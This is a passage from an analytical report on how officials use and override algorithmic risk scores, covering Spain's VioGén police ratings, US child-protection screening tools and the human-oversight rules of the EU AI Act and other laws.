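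Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. In late October, the department responded to a further report from the group, saying it regularly evaluates the tools and plans to publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relays a Guardian article.

Those results will be more useful if they cover what the pilots left out. The Home Office could measure how long caseworkers keep a transcript open, instead of asking them to log their own times, and count how often caseworkers notice errors planted in summaries of closed cases. The Home Office already logs every question put to the search tool, so specialists could compare a random sample of answers with the country notes without giving caseworkers extra work.

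## Police risk ratings for domestic violence in Spain

When a Spanish police officer takes a report of domestic violence, software rates the risk, and its rating sets the minimum protection that police must give the victim. The officer can raise the rating but not lower it, and so has less freedom than a British asylum caseworker, who can ignore an AI summary and work from the transcript.

Spain introduced the software, VioGén, in 2007 for cases of violence by men against their current or former female partners. The national police, the Guardia Civil and hundreds of local forces use it, while Catalonia and the Basque Country have their own police and risk scales. The current rules are in the interior ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad*, which took effect on 30 June 2025.

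### From the questionnaire to the protection

The officer who investigates the report fills in a questionnaire about the violence, the man, and the woman's circumstances. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes a version with 39 items, such as whether the man had used a weapon, whether he was jealous or unemployed, and whether the woman was pregnant or depended on him for money. The officer is supposed to check the woman's account against witnesses, documents and police records.

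A formula, which the ministry has not disclosed, turns the answers into a risk level. It does not learn from new cases. The officer must complete the assessment before the woman leaves the station but can redo it for up to 72 hours as more information arrives. The judge and prosecutor then receive the level and the answers.

Within 15 days, officers use a second questionnaire to reassess the risk for most women rated above the lowest level. The risk level then determines how often they repeat the questionnaire.

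| Level | Examples of police measures | Reassess within | Approximate number in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | 60 days with court measures, 90 without | 1 |
| Medium | Occasional patrols near the woman's home and workplace | 30 days | 3 |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements | 7 days | 13 |
| Extreme | Permanent guard for the woman, intensive monitoring of the man | 72 hours | 30 |

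The measures are mandatory, and each risk level includes the measures for the levels below it. If a station lacks the staff to carry them out, the officer must tell a superior and record the problem.

There is little good public data on how long these assessments take. AlgorithmWatch reports that the process after a woman comes to the police takes "at least a couple of hours", but this covers more than the questionnaire. The ministry does not appear to have published how long a reassessment takes. By January 2025, police had made more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women, which is between eight and nine per woman and roughly 400,000 a year. At an assumed 30 minutes each, they would take about 200,000 hours a year, not counting time spent protecting the women. Police would spend some of those hours even without VioGén, because they would still have to judge how much danger each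 woman was in.

Raising a woman's risk rating creates more work for police. For example, if an officer reassesses 30 medium-risk women once a month, then raises five of them to high risk and has to reassess those five weekly, her monthly reassessments increase from 30 to about 46. Someone also has to watch the five accused men more closely.

### Ratings that can only go up

Under the 2025 rules, an officer can raise the risk level if she sees signs of danger that the questionnaire does not cover. This also applies to reassessments. The instruction's detailed rules allow only increases, although its introductory definitions use looser wording, under which officers can "modify" the result.

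In 2020, AlgorithmWatch likewise mentioned only increases in the risk level. But in *Eficacia predictiva de la valoración policial del riesgo*, López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and Andrés-Pueyo (2016) wrote that an officer who disagreed could change the level by giving a justification, without specifying whether the officer could raise it, lower it or both.

Allowing only increases makes sense because unnecessary protection wastes police time, while too little could lead to a woman's death. But the rule makes officers appear to agree with the software more than they do. Suppose an officer thinks that 80 of 100 ratings are right, five are too low and 15 are too high. She raises the five but can't lower the 15, so her recorded agreement rate is 95%, although she agrees with only 80% of the ratings.

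An officer can also influence the risk level through her answers. If she thinks a rating is too high, she might reconsider whether the man's behaviour counts as "jealous" and fill in the questionnaire again. Records of overrides would not show this. There is no evidence of how often it happens, but the ministry could find out by comparing successive versions of the same questionnaire.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

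The most widely cited figure on VioGén is that officers keep the automatic rating in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* presents it as one of the most concerning findings of its external audit, begun in 2021. But the figure is older than the audit. AlgorithmWatch attributes it to an unnamed 2014 study, possibly the validation study by Zurita from that year that López-Ossorio and colleagues cite.

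The figure therefore describes officers' behaviour more than a decade ago, and the software has changed since. In March 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, which estimates the risk of a lethal attack and can raise the risk level automatically. The number of women rated at extreme risk then rose, and the number rated at high risk almost doubled. Officers may have had less reason to raise ratings themselves once the software did so more often.

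In 2025 the ministry abolished the lowest of the five risk levels, "not appreciated", which meant that the software had detected no particular risk. Before then, an officer who raised a woman's rating from that level to "low" was overriding the software. The officer would now have nothing to change, because "low" is the lowest level. The agreement rate could therefore rise even if officers scrutinised the ratings exactly as before.

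The 95% agreement rate cannot prove Eticas's conclusion that the decision "is being left to an algorithm", especially when officers have no power to lower a rating. The conclusion may still be true in some stations.

### How well the ratings predict new violence

López-Ossorio and colleagues followed 407 women who reported violence to the national police in Madrid between November 2013 and January 2014. The table shows how many reported new violence by the same man within three months.

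| Initial level | Women | Reported new violence |
|---|---|---|
| Not appreciated | 211 | 3 (1.4%) |
| Low | 157 | 12 (7.6%) |
| Medium | 38 | 5 (13.2%) |
| High | 1 | 0 |

The ratings put the women in a sensible order of risk, though the numbers are small. The researchers report a sensitivity of 85%, meaning the software had detected a risk for 17 of the 20 women who reported new violence, but this includes women rated "low". Five of the 20, or 25%, were rated medium or above. The second figure matters more to the women because police patrols begin at medium under the current rules.

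The ratings also went out of date quickly. The researchers measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that the software rates a woman who will suffer new violence above one who will not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The software's AUC was 0.71 at three months but only 0.58 at six. By then, 49 women had reported new violence, including 19 whom the software had placed at the lowest level. These results strongly support the scheduled reassessments, despite the work they create.

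AlgorithmWatch reports that a later study by the ministry's team, from 2017, found AUC values between 0.658 and 0.8. The people who ran these studies also helped to run or advise VioGén, so independent checks are valuable. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) presents an assessment by university researchers in Valencia, mostly completed in 2022. They found that the available data were consistent with the ministry's claim that VioGén reduces repeat violence. The software was good at identifying low risk, since most women rated low risk suffered no further assault, but many high ratings were false alarms.

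Some of those apparent false alarms may be cases where police protection worked. If police watch a dangerous man closely and he stays away, the records show a high rating with no new violence. Officers see the same thing and may conclude that the software overestimates the risk.

The Valencia team also found signs that VioGén protected women born outside Spain less effectively, though it warned that its data were incomplete.

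### Women killed after a low rating

In 2022, police in Madrid accepted a low risk rating for Lobna Hemid, and she went home without further protection. Her husband was released after a night in custody and killed her seven weeks later. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes the case. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) cites figures from the investigation showing that current or former partners had killed at least 247 women since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. About 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk had reported further harm.

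According to a leaked judicial document, 14 of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker had a rating of "low" or below. But the software placed 90% of the Madrid sample at these two lowest levels. If that share was typical, 13 or 14 of the 15 would have had low ratings even if the ratings were unrelated to who was killed. The count is therefore weak evidence about how much officers deferred to the ratings, but it suggests that the ratings at the time were poor at identifying women in danger of homicide.

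Such killings are very hard to predict because they are rare. Juan José López Ossorio, the ministry psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early years, puts the chance that a woman will be killed after reporting at about one in 10,000. The rate based on the 247 deaths among some 830,000 women is higher, at about three in 10,000, perhaps because it covers a longer period. Suppose 10 of 100,000 women will be killed, and a much better tool flags 10,000 of the 100,000, including eight of the 10 who will be killed. Only one flag in 1,250 would precede a killing. Guarding all 10,000 flagged women around the clock would take more than 40,000 full-time officers.

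Answers to the questionnaire may also be incomplete. In 222 of the 407 Madrid cases, the victim was the only source of information. Ángeles Carmona, who headed the judiciary's domestic violence observatory, told AlgorithmWatch about a woman who reported only that her husband had stolen her car keys, because she was too frightened to say more. He killed her the next day. An officer working without software might also have missed the danger.

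Judges can also defer to a police risk rating. In 2018, Itziar P., a psychologist in Castellón, reported her husband's threats, some of which she had recorded. Police rated the risk as low. Partly because of that rating, a judge refused to stop him seeing their two daughters, and seven months later he killed both girls. According to her lawyer, the questionnaires did not properly cover the risk to children until after this case. The officer may therefore have answered every question correctly and still given the judge a rating that reflected little of the risk to the girls.

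To show that deference to the software caused a death, investigators would need evidence that the officer would have chosen a higher risk level without it, and that the extra protection would probably have prevented the killing. The published accounts of these cases do not include this evidence.

### Why officers might keep the rating

Officers may keep most ratings simply because they seem reasonable. Officers and the software rely on much the same information, so their ratings should often match. When the answer to a question is unclear, officers may also choose the one that fits their own impression of the danger, much as officers in the Dutch police experiment followed recommendations that fitted their intuition.

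Critics told AlgorithmWatch that some officers rely on the software blindly and that few have enough training in domestic violence. In 2017 the Guardia Civil had only 654 specialists in its teams for women and children, fewer than one per station. A general patrol officer may see little reason to trust her own judgment over a national system's rating.

Lack of time could have the same effect. Raising a risk level commits colleagues to more patrols and reassessments, so an officer who mildly doubts a rating may leave it unchanged, particularly if she knows the station is short of staff.

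Fear of blame is harder to interpret. If a woman is killed after a low rating, the officer can point out that they followed the software, but someone may ask why they did not raise the rating. If the officer raises the rating and no violence follows, the worst complaint is likely to be about wasted resources. An officer worried about blame might therefore raise more ratings. Fear of blame could explain the 95% only if officers believed that the software protects them from criticism.

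The ministry could start to separate these explanations by asking some officers to record their own rating after the interview, before they complete the questionnaire. If their ratings matched the software's in 95% of cases, there would be little disagreement to explain. If they rated the risk higher than the software did in 15% of cases but raised its rating in only 5%, something would be stopping them from acting on their judgement.

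Staffing records could help show whether workload keeps officers from raising ratings. If so, officers would raise fewer ratings on busy shifts, even for similar cases. Researchers could help separate out the effect of trust in the tool by giving officers closed cases with deliberately lowered ratings, because raising those ratings would create no work and expose nobody to blame. A rise in overrides after a widely reported killing would suggest that fear of blame affects officers' decisions, although the news might also make them more alert to danger. Specialists could assess a sample of the original files without seeing the ratings, to help judge whether the ratings officers left unchanged were reasonable.

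### The ministry's response

The ministry announced the 2025 changes after questions about VioGén's effectiveness, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). In its instruction, the ministry acknowledges that some women whose risk was rated "not appreciated" later suffered assaults that could be serious. The new name for this bottom level is more honest, but it does not improve the software's predictions. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that the new model also makes the algorithms more precise, but outsiders cannot check this without the formula and better data.

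Some victims' organisations think that even the "low" rating should be abolished, because reporting a violent man can provoke him. Every woman would then get at least the medium level of protection. Police would also have to schedule reassessments at least three times as often for women who are now rated low risk and have no court measures, which might leave officers less time for the women in the greatest danger.

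The instruction also requires officers to tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it. In Eticas' audit, only 35% of women knew their risk level. If a woman was threatened with a weapon and hears that the officer recorded no such threats, she can correct the mistake.

The ministry has done less to allow outside scrutiny. Eticas says it has offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit several times since 2018, and that the ministry welcomed the idea but did not act on it. Martínez Garay recommends publishing anonymised case data, as Catalonia already does for RisCanvi, its risk tool for prisoners. If those data included the automatic level, the final level and the officer's reason for any change, researchers could replace the 2014 figure with a current one.

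## Risk scores in child-protection screening

Spanish police build a risk rating from answers an officer gathers for each case. American child-protection agencies can get a score before anyone has spoken to the family, because software calculates it from records the authorities already hold. A screener reads an allegation, such as a teacher's report that a pupil keeps coming to school hungry, then looks at the score and decides whether to send an investigator. If she decides not to, the family may never learn that anyone reported them.

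A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or put a family through an intrusive investigation for no reason. Agencies can't investigate every report, so a needless visit also uses time that another child may need. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey that found 26 states had considered predictive tools for child welfare and 11 were using them.

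### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested a risk score in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Their analysis covers 4,681 children from 2,832 reports. They randomly assigned households to two groups, and the workers who decided whether to investigate could see the score for only one of them. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again.

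Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. One worker read the allegation aloud, and then another, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. The team also checked its own records and discussed the family, and its decision had to be unanimous. It chose to investigate about 30% of the reports.

The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. The predicted chance is less than 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The formula relies mostly on the household's past contact with child protection and does not use the current allegation. Workers could look up nearly all the same history themselves. The screen emphasised the highest score in the household but showed no reasons for it.

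Managers encouraged workers to consult the score but did not require them to, and trained them not to base decisions on it alone. For example, a child with no recorded history might get a low score, but state law would still require an investigation if the caller clearly alleged sexual abuse. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

### Fewer injuries, but by an uncertain amount

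Grimon and Mills linked the children to hospital records from across the state. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries. The 90% confidence interval for this reduction is about 2% to about 39%. A 95% interval, which is more common, would include no effect.

The researchers also combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect into an index of harm. This index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a 90% interval from 0.009 to 0.091, which meets the usual standard of statistical significance. However, they had chosen only the six outcomes before the trial, and not how to combine them. When they instead counted each relevant visit once, the fall was about 13% and only borderline significant.

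The groups differed most clearly among the children with the most harm. About 1.5% of children in the group without the tool were among the 1% of the whole sample with the most harm, compared with about 0.6% in the group with the tool. This comparison was not part of the original plan either.

In 11% of the cases assigned to the tool, the score was temporarily unavailable when workers tried to look it up. Children in those cases did no better than children in the group without the tool, which suggests that seeing the score mattered. The tool had no significant effect on foster-care placements or new reports, but the trial was too small to detect even a large effect on placements.

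About a third of the children who entered the trial are missing from the analysis, for reasons including siblings already in the trial and an error in the randomisation software. The remaining groups were similar at the outset, so the missing children probably do not explain the results. The trial is fairly good evidence that the tool helped children, but weak evidence of how much it helped.

### Different investigations in the same amount of time

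Teams with the tool did not investigate more children, nor did they investigate high-scoring children more often. With or without the tool, a child's score was almost unrelated to the chance of an investigation. An auditor who compared scores with decisions might conclude that the workers had ignored the tool.

Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm to health was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the risk-score tool, with a 90% interval from about 0.006 to 0.114. No investigation had protected these children, so teams had probably become better at recognising who was safe. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they investigated when teams had the tool, compared with 6% without it. Investigators did not normally see the score, so it is unlikely to have made them look harder.

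If teams left safer children alone, they must have sent investigators to children in more danger, because the two groups began with a similar mix of children. For overall harm to fall, those investigations must also have protected the children. This protection is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly.

An accurate high score is not always a good reason for another visit. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year. A team might learn more by asking what had changed since then, such as whether a violent former partner had moved back in.

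The teams' notes partly support this explanation. Notes written with the tool were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to include words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score spared workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation. Almost all the benefit came from harder cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. The changes in wording were small, though, and the researchers chose which words to count. A simple reminder to consider family history might have worked as well as the score.

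The tool did not clearly save time. Discussions averaged 20 minutes and were about one minute shorter with the score, but the 90% interval runs from 2.4 minutes shorter to 0.4 minutes longer. With five people, a 20-minute discussion takes 100 minutes of staff time. An agency that bought the tool to save staff time would probably be disappointed, even if its decisions improved.

### Whether the score could have decided alone

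Colorado law did not allow the county to let the score decide which children to investigate, so Grimon and Mills simulated that policy. They assumed that the agency would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores in the group without the tool. Some children whom teams had investigated would then have had no visit. They assumed these children would have been just as well off, which favours automation. For the children who would have gained a visit, they tried a range of possible benefits.

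Even under these assumptions, which favored the score, simulated children did slightly better when teams decided with the tool than when the score decided alone, as long as the assumed benefit of a visit was realistic. The difference was not statistically significant. The simulation therefore gives no clear reason to automate the decision, but it does not prove that teams with the tool prevent more harm.

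A milder option is to require an investigation whenever a child scores 20. Among children with that score whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 with it. Teams that could see the score were apparently already investigating most of the children such a rule was meant to reach, though this comparison is also imprecise.

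### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a rule of this kind. Its Allegheny Family Screening Tool, introduced in August 2016, also gives a score from 1 to 20. It draws on records of child protection, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. If a child's score for predicted risk of foster care reaches 18, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". A screener then needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

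A fault in the tool gave researchers a rare chance to test whether screeners deferred to its scores. Live database queries sometimes returned zero when a family had a relevant history, so some screeners saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes how researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those displayed, excluding cases in which the law required an investigation. If screeners had followed the displayed scores blindly, they would have treated cases with the same score alike, whether or not it was correct.

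| What the screen showed | What it should have shown | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 | The same or a lower score | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" label | Label right or wrong | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | No such label | 57% |

Screeners overrode 43% of the wrong mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels. The 34% includes the wrong labels, so the rate for correct labels must be lower. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, for example, screeners would have overridden about 32% of the correct ones.

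Not all of the other 57% were cases of harmful deference. Most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, so many of these families may have been just below the threshold. The caller's account may also have justified an investigation anyway. The data do not show what the same screener would have done with the correct score.

Screeners compensated better for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. They investigated cases that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even one more than 12 points too low. They compensated for scores that were too high only at the top of the scale, where they were less likely to investigate. This difference may reflect a reasonable preference for caution, since missing an abused child is usually worse than making an unnecessary visit.

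The investigators' later decisions suggest that screeners had good reasons to depart from the low scores. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency then provided services in more than half of those that should have scored higher and in 15% of the others.

Screeners could spot these errors partly because the fault affected the score and not the underlying records, so they could still find the history the tool had missed in the county's database. A border guard can't make the same check when a visitor's exit is missing from the Entry/Exit System, because the record itself is wrong. Allegheny's screeners had also learned to assess cases before the tool existed, and people who start the job with a score on the screen may be less able to assess cases without one.

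Screeners can make good decisions in individual cases without discovering a fault in the software. The researchers suggest that screeners might have discovered the fault if the screen had shown the facts behind each score. But they might also have trusted those facts and stopped opening the original records, which would have made the errors harder to catch.

### What screeners know and what managers require

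A screener has information the score does not take into account. A caller may say that a child's father has just come out of prison, or that the grandmother has already taken the child to her home. The screener may also know that a colleague visited last week. The score estimates what could happen over the next two years, while the screener has to judge whether the child needs a visit now.

Saxena and Guha summarise interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, who found that Allegheny screeners received little information about how the tool worked. The screeners considered it unreliable because it behaved in unexpected ways, and they made a shared game of learning about it. Workers who must guess how a score works may find it hard to tell an unusual case from a faulty result.

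According to Saxena and Guha, the tool was voluntary at first but became compulsory after workers did not engage with it enough. The approval rule adds to the pressure on screeners, although they still departed from a third of the mandatory labels.

### Whether the score carries over past surveillance

Critics object that records of past agency contact partly measure which families the agency has watched. If two families have the same problems, but one uses public services and the other pays for private help, the first may have a longer government record and so a higher score. Placement in foster care is also an imperfect measure of danger, because it depends on earlier decisions by workers and courts.

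Saxena and Guha describe research by Gerchick and colleagues, who argue that the Allegheny tool makes families "risky by association". The tool combines scores across a household and can count a relative's old contact with the criminal justice system. Oregon dropped its tool in 2022 amid concerns about racial bias.

The Colorado simulation supports part of this objection. Following the score alone would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than teams ordered without it, apparently without preventing more harm than teams with the tool did. Teams that could see the score did not create the same disparities, perhaps because they gave other evidence more weight.

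The tool may have reduced an existing disparity affecting Black children. Without it, teams were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. (Grimon and Mills report this figure in their regression results but give 60 in their text.) With the tool, the gap almost disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and the result was not statistically significant in the preregistered version of the analysis.

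The evidence on disparities in children's health is even weaker. The estimated gaps in harm shrank by 55% to 82% for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children, but none of the changes was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a software error.

In Allegheny County, investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the county introduced its risk score. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found that decisions based on the score alone would have been racially biased. Workers reduced this bias by overriding the score.

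A score based on unequal surveillance therefore need not make decisions more unequal if workers have the evidence and freedom to depart from it. But workers could make the inequality worse if they followed the score selectively, trusting high scores mainly for families they already suspected.

### Data entry and edited scores

The screening tools in Colorado and Pennsylvania use existing records, so a screener can get a score without filling in a form. Other child-protection tools add much more work. Saxena and Guha spent two years studying a private agency in Wisconsin that takes over cases after an investigation confirms abuse or neglect. They observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff.

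The Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS) frustrated staff more than any other tool. It has 104 items about a child's needs, behaviour and strengths. Caseworkers complete it within 30 days of a child entering the system or moving to a new home, and then every six months. A caseworker with 20 one-child cases would have to rate more than 4,000 items a year.

CANS began as a way for professionals to share information about a child. The Wisconsin system also uses the ratings to recommend mental health services, choose a level of foster care and calculate how much to pay the foster parents. Foster parents are paid more for a child with greater needs, which gives adults a reason to exaggerate those needs. If a foster parent helps a child recover, the payment can fall at the next assessment.

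Caseworkers responded by editing the ratings. One child became seriously ill around the holidays every year, and a foster parent had to stop working to provide full-time care. The tool considered only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the ratings in advance. In other cases they exaggerated a child's needs to keep a foster home from closing, or changed the ratings because the recommended type of home had no places.

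Saxena and Guha call this "repair work" because caseworkers were trying to correct problems the tool had created. It may have helped individual children, but it also made the data less reliable. Some children went to therapy they did not need because their records exaggerated their problems. Any model later trained on those records would learn from the caseworkers' workarounds.

The edited ratings also hide caseworkers' disagreement with the tool. Similarly, changed answers could inflate the high agreement rate in Spanish police ratings. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) report from an earlier eight-month study that 80% of interviewees thought CANS had restricted their professional judgement.

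Scoring meetings take time too, but staff found some of them useful. The agency developed a second tool, 7ei, to track seven aspects of a child's trauma and relationships. Teams discussed these in planning meetings scheduled for 90 minutes, so a meeting of six people would take nine hours of staff time. The agency trained one person on each team to handle the scoring so that the others could concentrate on the discussion. Supervisors said the meetings helped them connect a child's behaviour with past events and support inexperienced staff. Teams would have had to discuss these cases anyway, so only part of the nine hours counts as extra work.

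A tool can also move work to another team. Saxena and Guha describe one that assesses the risk of sex trafficking and refers children to a specialist unit. The unit received many more cases but no additional resources, and the children who most needed its help got too little attention. A time study of the caseworkers who made the referrals would not have shown these effects on the unit and the children.

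### What a border booth lacks

The Colorado workers knew they had important evidence that the score left out. They also heard the allegation before anyone looked up the score. Grimon and Mills think this separation helped because workers could see what they could add. A border guard checking a face match has no comparable advantage, since she looks at the same two pictures as the software.

Team discussion may also have helped. If one worker gives a high score too much weight, another can point out that the agency visited the family last month. But every decision in the trial came from a team, so the researchers could not compare teams with individuals, and larger teams did not clearly prevent more harm than smaller ones. A border guard usually makes the first decision alone, and even at two minutes per traveller, she has a fiftieth of the staff time a Colorado team spent on a report.

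Colorado's workers could also override the score without permission or a written justification, which probably made it easier to use the score as one piece of evidence. But Allegheny's screeners corrected many errors even though they needed approval to reject the highest scores. Access to good evidence may therefore matter more than an easy override. A guard who could dismiss a warning with one click would still need some way to tell whether it was wrong.

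Child-protection screening is more like secondary inspection than the booth, because the officer in secondary inspection has time to question the traveller, open other records and consult a colleague. A border agency could reserve a risk score for that stage and show it only after the officer had heard the traveller's account. The agency would then need another way to decide whom to send to secondary inspection, which is the decision border agencies most want a score for.

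## Laws that require an officer to review the output

Colorado's child-protection teams could ignore a risk score because their managers allowed it. The European Union is introducing a legal requirement that officers have a similar freedom with many government tools. Other governments also rely on an officer's review to catch faulty outputs, but their laws differ in what the officer must do. Some of these laws give people less protection once an officer is involved.

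### What the EU's AI Act asks of officers

The AI Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission lists four high-risk uses in migration, asylum and border control, including assessing the risk a traveller poses and helping officials examine visa or asylum applications.

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. The 2026 text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the supplier of a high-risk system to enable the people who oversee it to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. These overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and to stop the system.

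This duty does not require anyone to measure how often officers follow wrong outputs. A supplier might try to meet it with an on-screen warning and a training course. In Skitka's experiments, a reminder to verify did not reduce errors, and training reduced only one of the two kinds. Explaining a system's limits can even increase reliance on it. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes an experiment in which people came to distrust an automated aid after seeing it make mistakes. When researchers explained why it might err, people trusted and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve that trust.

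The duties of the agency that uses the system may affect an officer's daily work more. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the agency must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them "the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and, in most cases, tell people that it is using the system to help make decisions about them. A visa officer might therefore have to learn how the tool works, compare its output with the file, report suspected faults and add a notice to her letters.

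Neither article sets a minimum time for checking an output. A regulator could interpret "necessary support" to include enough time, but an agency might argue that a manual and a helpline are sufficient. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) also weakened a general duty on training, so agencies must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

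Letting officers disregard an output can also cause harm. Kazim and Tomlinson cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override the algorithm to impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on similar white defendants. An agency that gave officers all the freedom Article 14 requires could get the same result unless it also checked whom their overrides affected.

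### Two people for some identifications

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching for wanted people's faces in a crowd. An agency may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

This rule covers little of a border guard's ordinary work. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as passport gates. The Act also defines remote identification as identification without the person's active involvement, so the rule probably does not cover a search using fingerprints that a traveller gives at a desk either.

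Even for remote identification, the two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. An agency can't exempt itself just because it is short of staff. But these services are among the most likely to use remote identification, so broad exemptions could leave the rule with little effect. Article 26 separately bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a face search of recorded footage, but it does not specify how much other evidence they need.

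A second check can require many more staff. Suppose a police unit receives 300 possible matches a day, 200 of them right, and each takes six minutes to check. Checking every match once takes 30 hours. If the first officers accept all the right matches and 20 of the wrong ones, second officers must check 220 matches, which takes another 22 hours. If each officer can spend six hours a day on checks, the unit needs nine officers instead of five.

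A second officer may make the same mistakes as the first, because both see the same faces, perhaps with the same score beside them. If the second officers also miss a fifth of the wrong matches, and their mistakes are unrelated to the first officers', only four of the 20 wrong matches will remain. Suppose instead that 15 of the 100 wrong matches are so convincing that every officer accepts them, and that each officer accepts one in 17 of the other 85. Each officer still misses 20 of the 100, but about 15 get past both. The extra 22 hours then prevent about five wrong identifications a day instead of 16.

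The unit could make the checks more independent by hiding the score and the first officer's decision from the second officer, since wrong labels made people worse at comparing faces in the experiments. It would also have to send her some of the matches the first officer had rejected, or she would know that a colleague had accepted every match she saw. Rechecking all 300 matches would take 30 extra hours instead of 22. More independent checks would still not help with a genuine lookalike, for which she would need different evidence, such as fingerprints or an identity document.

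Article 14 requires "separate" verification but does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer. An explanatory passage in the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and lets one of them be the system's operator. The passage also states that the requirement should not create an unnecessary burden.

### When the European rules take effect

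The EU originally planned to apply these duties from 2 August 2026. It postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| System | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| New systems for listed uses, such as policing, visas and asylum | 2 December 2027 |
| Public authorities' systems already in use by then | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
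| AI in certain large EU databases, in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The database deadline appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. Springlex's *Annex X* lists the databases, which include the Schengen Information System (alerts on people and objects), the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS. ETIAS has no launch date, so any AI in it could miss the 2027 cut-off and lose the extension.

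Article 14 may not cover some outputs. Software that only subtracts days from a 90-day limit is probably too simple to count as AI under the Act. The Act's rules on automation bias may therefore not apply when a border guard sees a false overstay flag, even though a traveller could be sent home because of it.

### Whether an officer's involvement removes safeguards

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that make or support an administrative decision at any point in the process. It therefore applies even when an officer makes the final decision, as immigration department officers do on visas.

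Under the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must publish an impact assessment before putting a system into use and update it if the system's function changes. The assessment places the system on one of four levels. Systems at the top three levels must undergo peer review, according to the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. A person must make the final decision at the top two levels, but a system may decide without an officer at the lower two. The visitor-visa tool is rated "moderate", the second-lowest level, so the directive itself does not require an officer to make the final decision.

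British data protection law lets people demand human intervention and contest the decision when a significant decision about them is solely automated. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. An official's involvement should count as meaningful if she examines the case herself and can change the result, but not if she clicks "accept" without looking.

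Many officials' reviews will fall between meaningful involvement and rubber-stamping. A Home Office caseworker might examine her first few recommendations of the day properly and rush the last ten to meet her target. If her involvement counts as meaningful in every case, nobody gets the extra safeguards, including the people whose cases she barely read. The Home Office therefore has a reason to describe her review as more thorough than it is.

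In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI. Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, writes that the safeguards include an impact assessment, adequate training, a chance to appeal and a way for the public to comment. An agency's chief AI officer can waive them. The safeguards apply only if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects on rights or safety.

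| Rule | Effect of an officer making the final decision |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Oversight duties still apply if the system is high-risk |
| Canadian directive | The directive still applies |
| British data protection law | Extra safeguards do not apply if the officer's involvement is meaningful |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Safeguards apply only if the output is still a principal basis |

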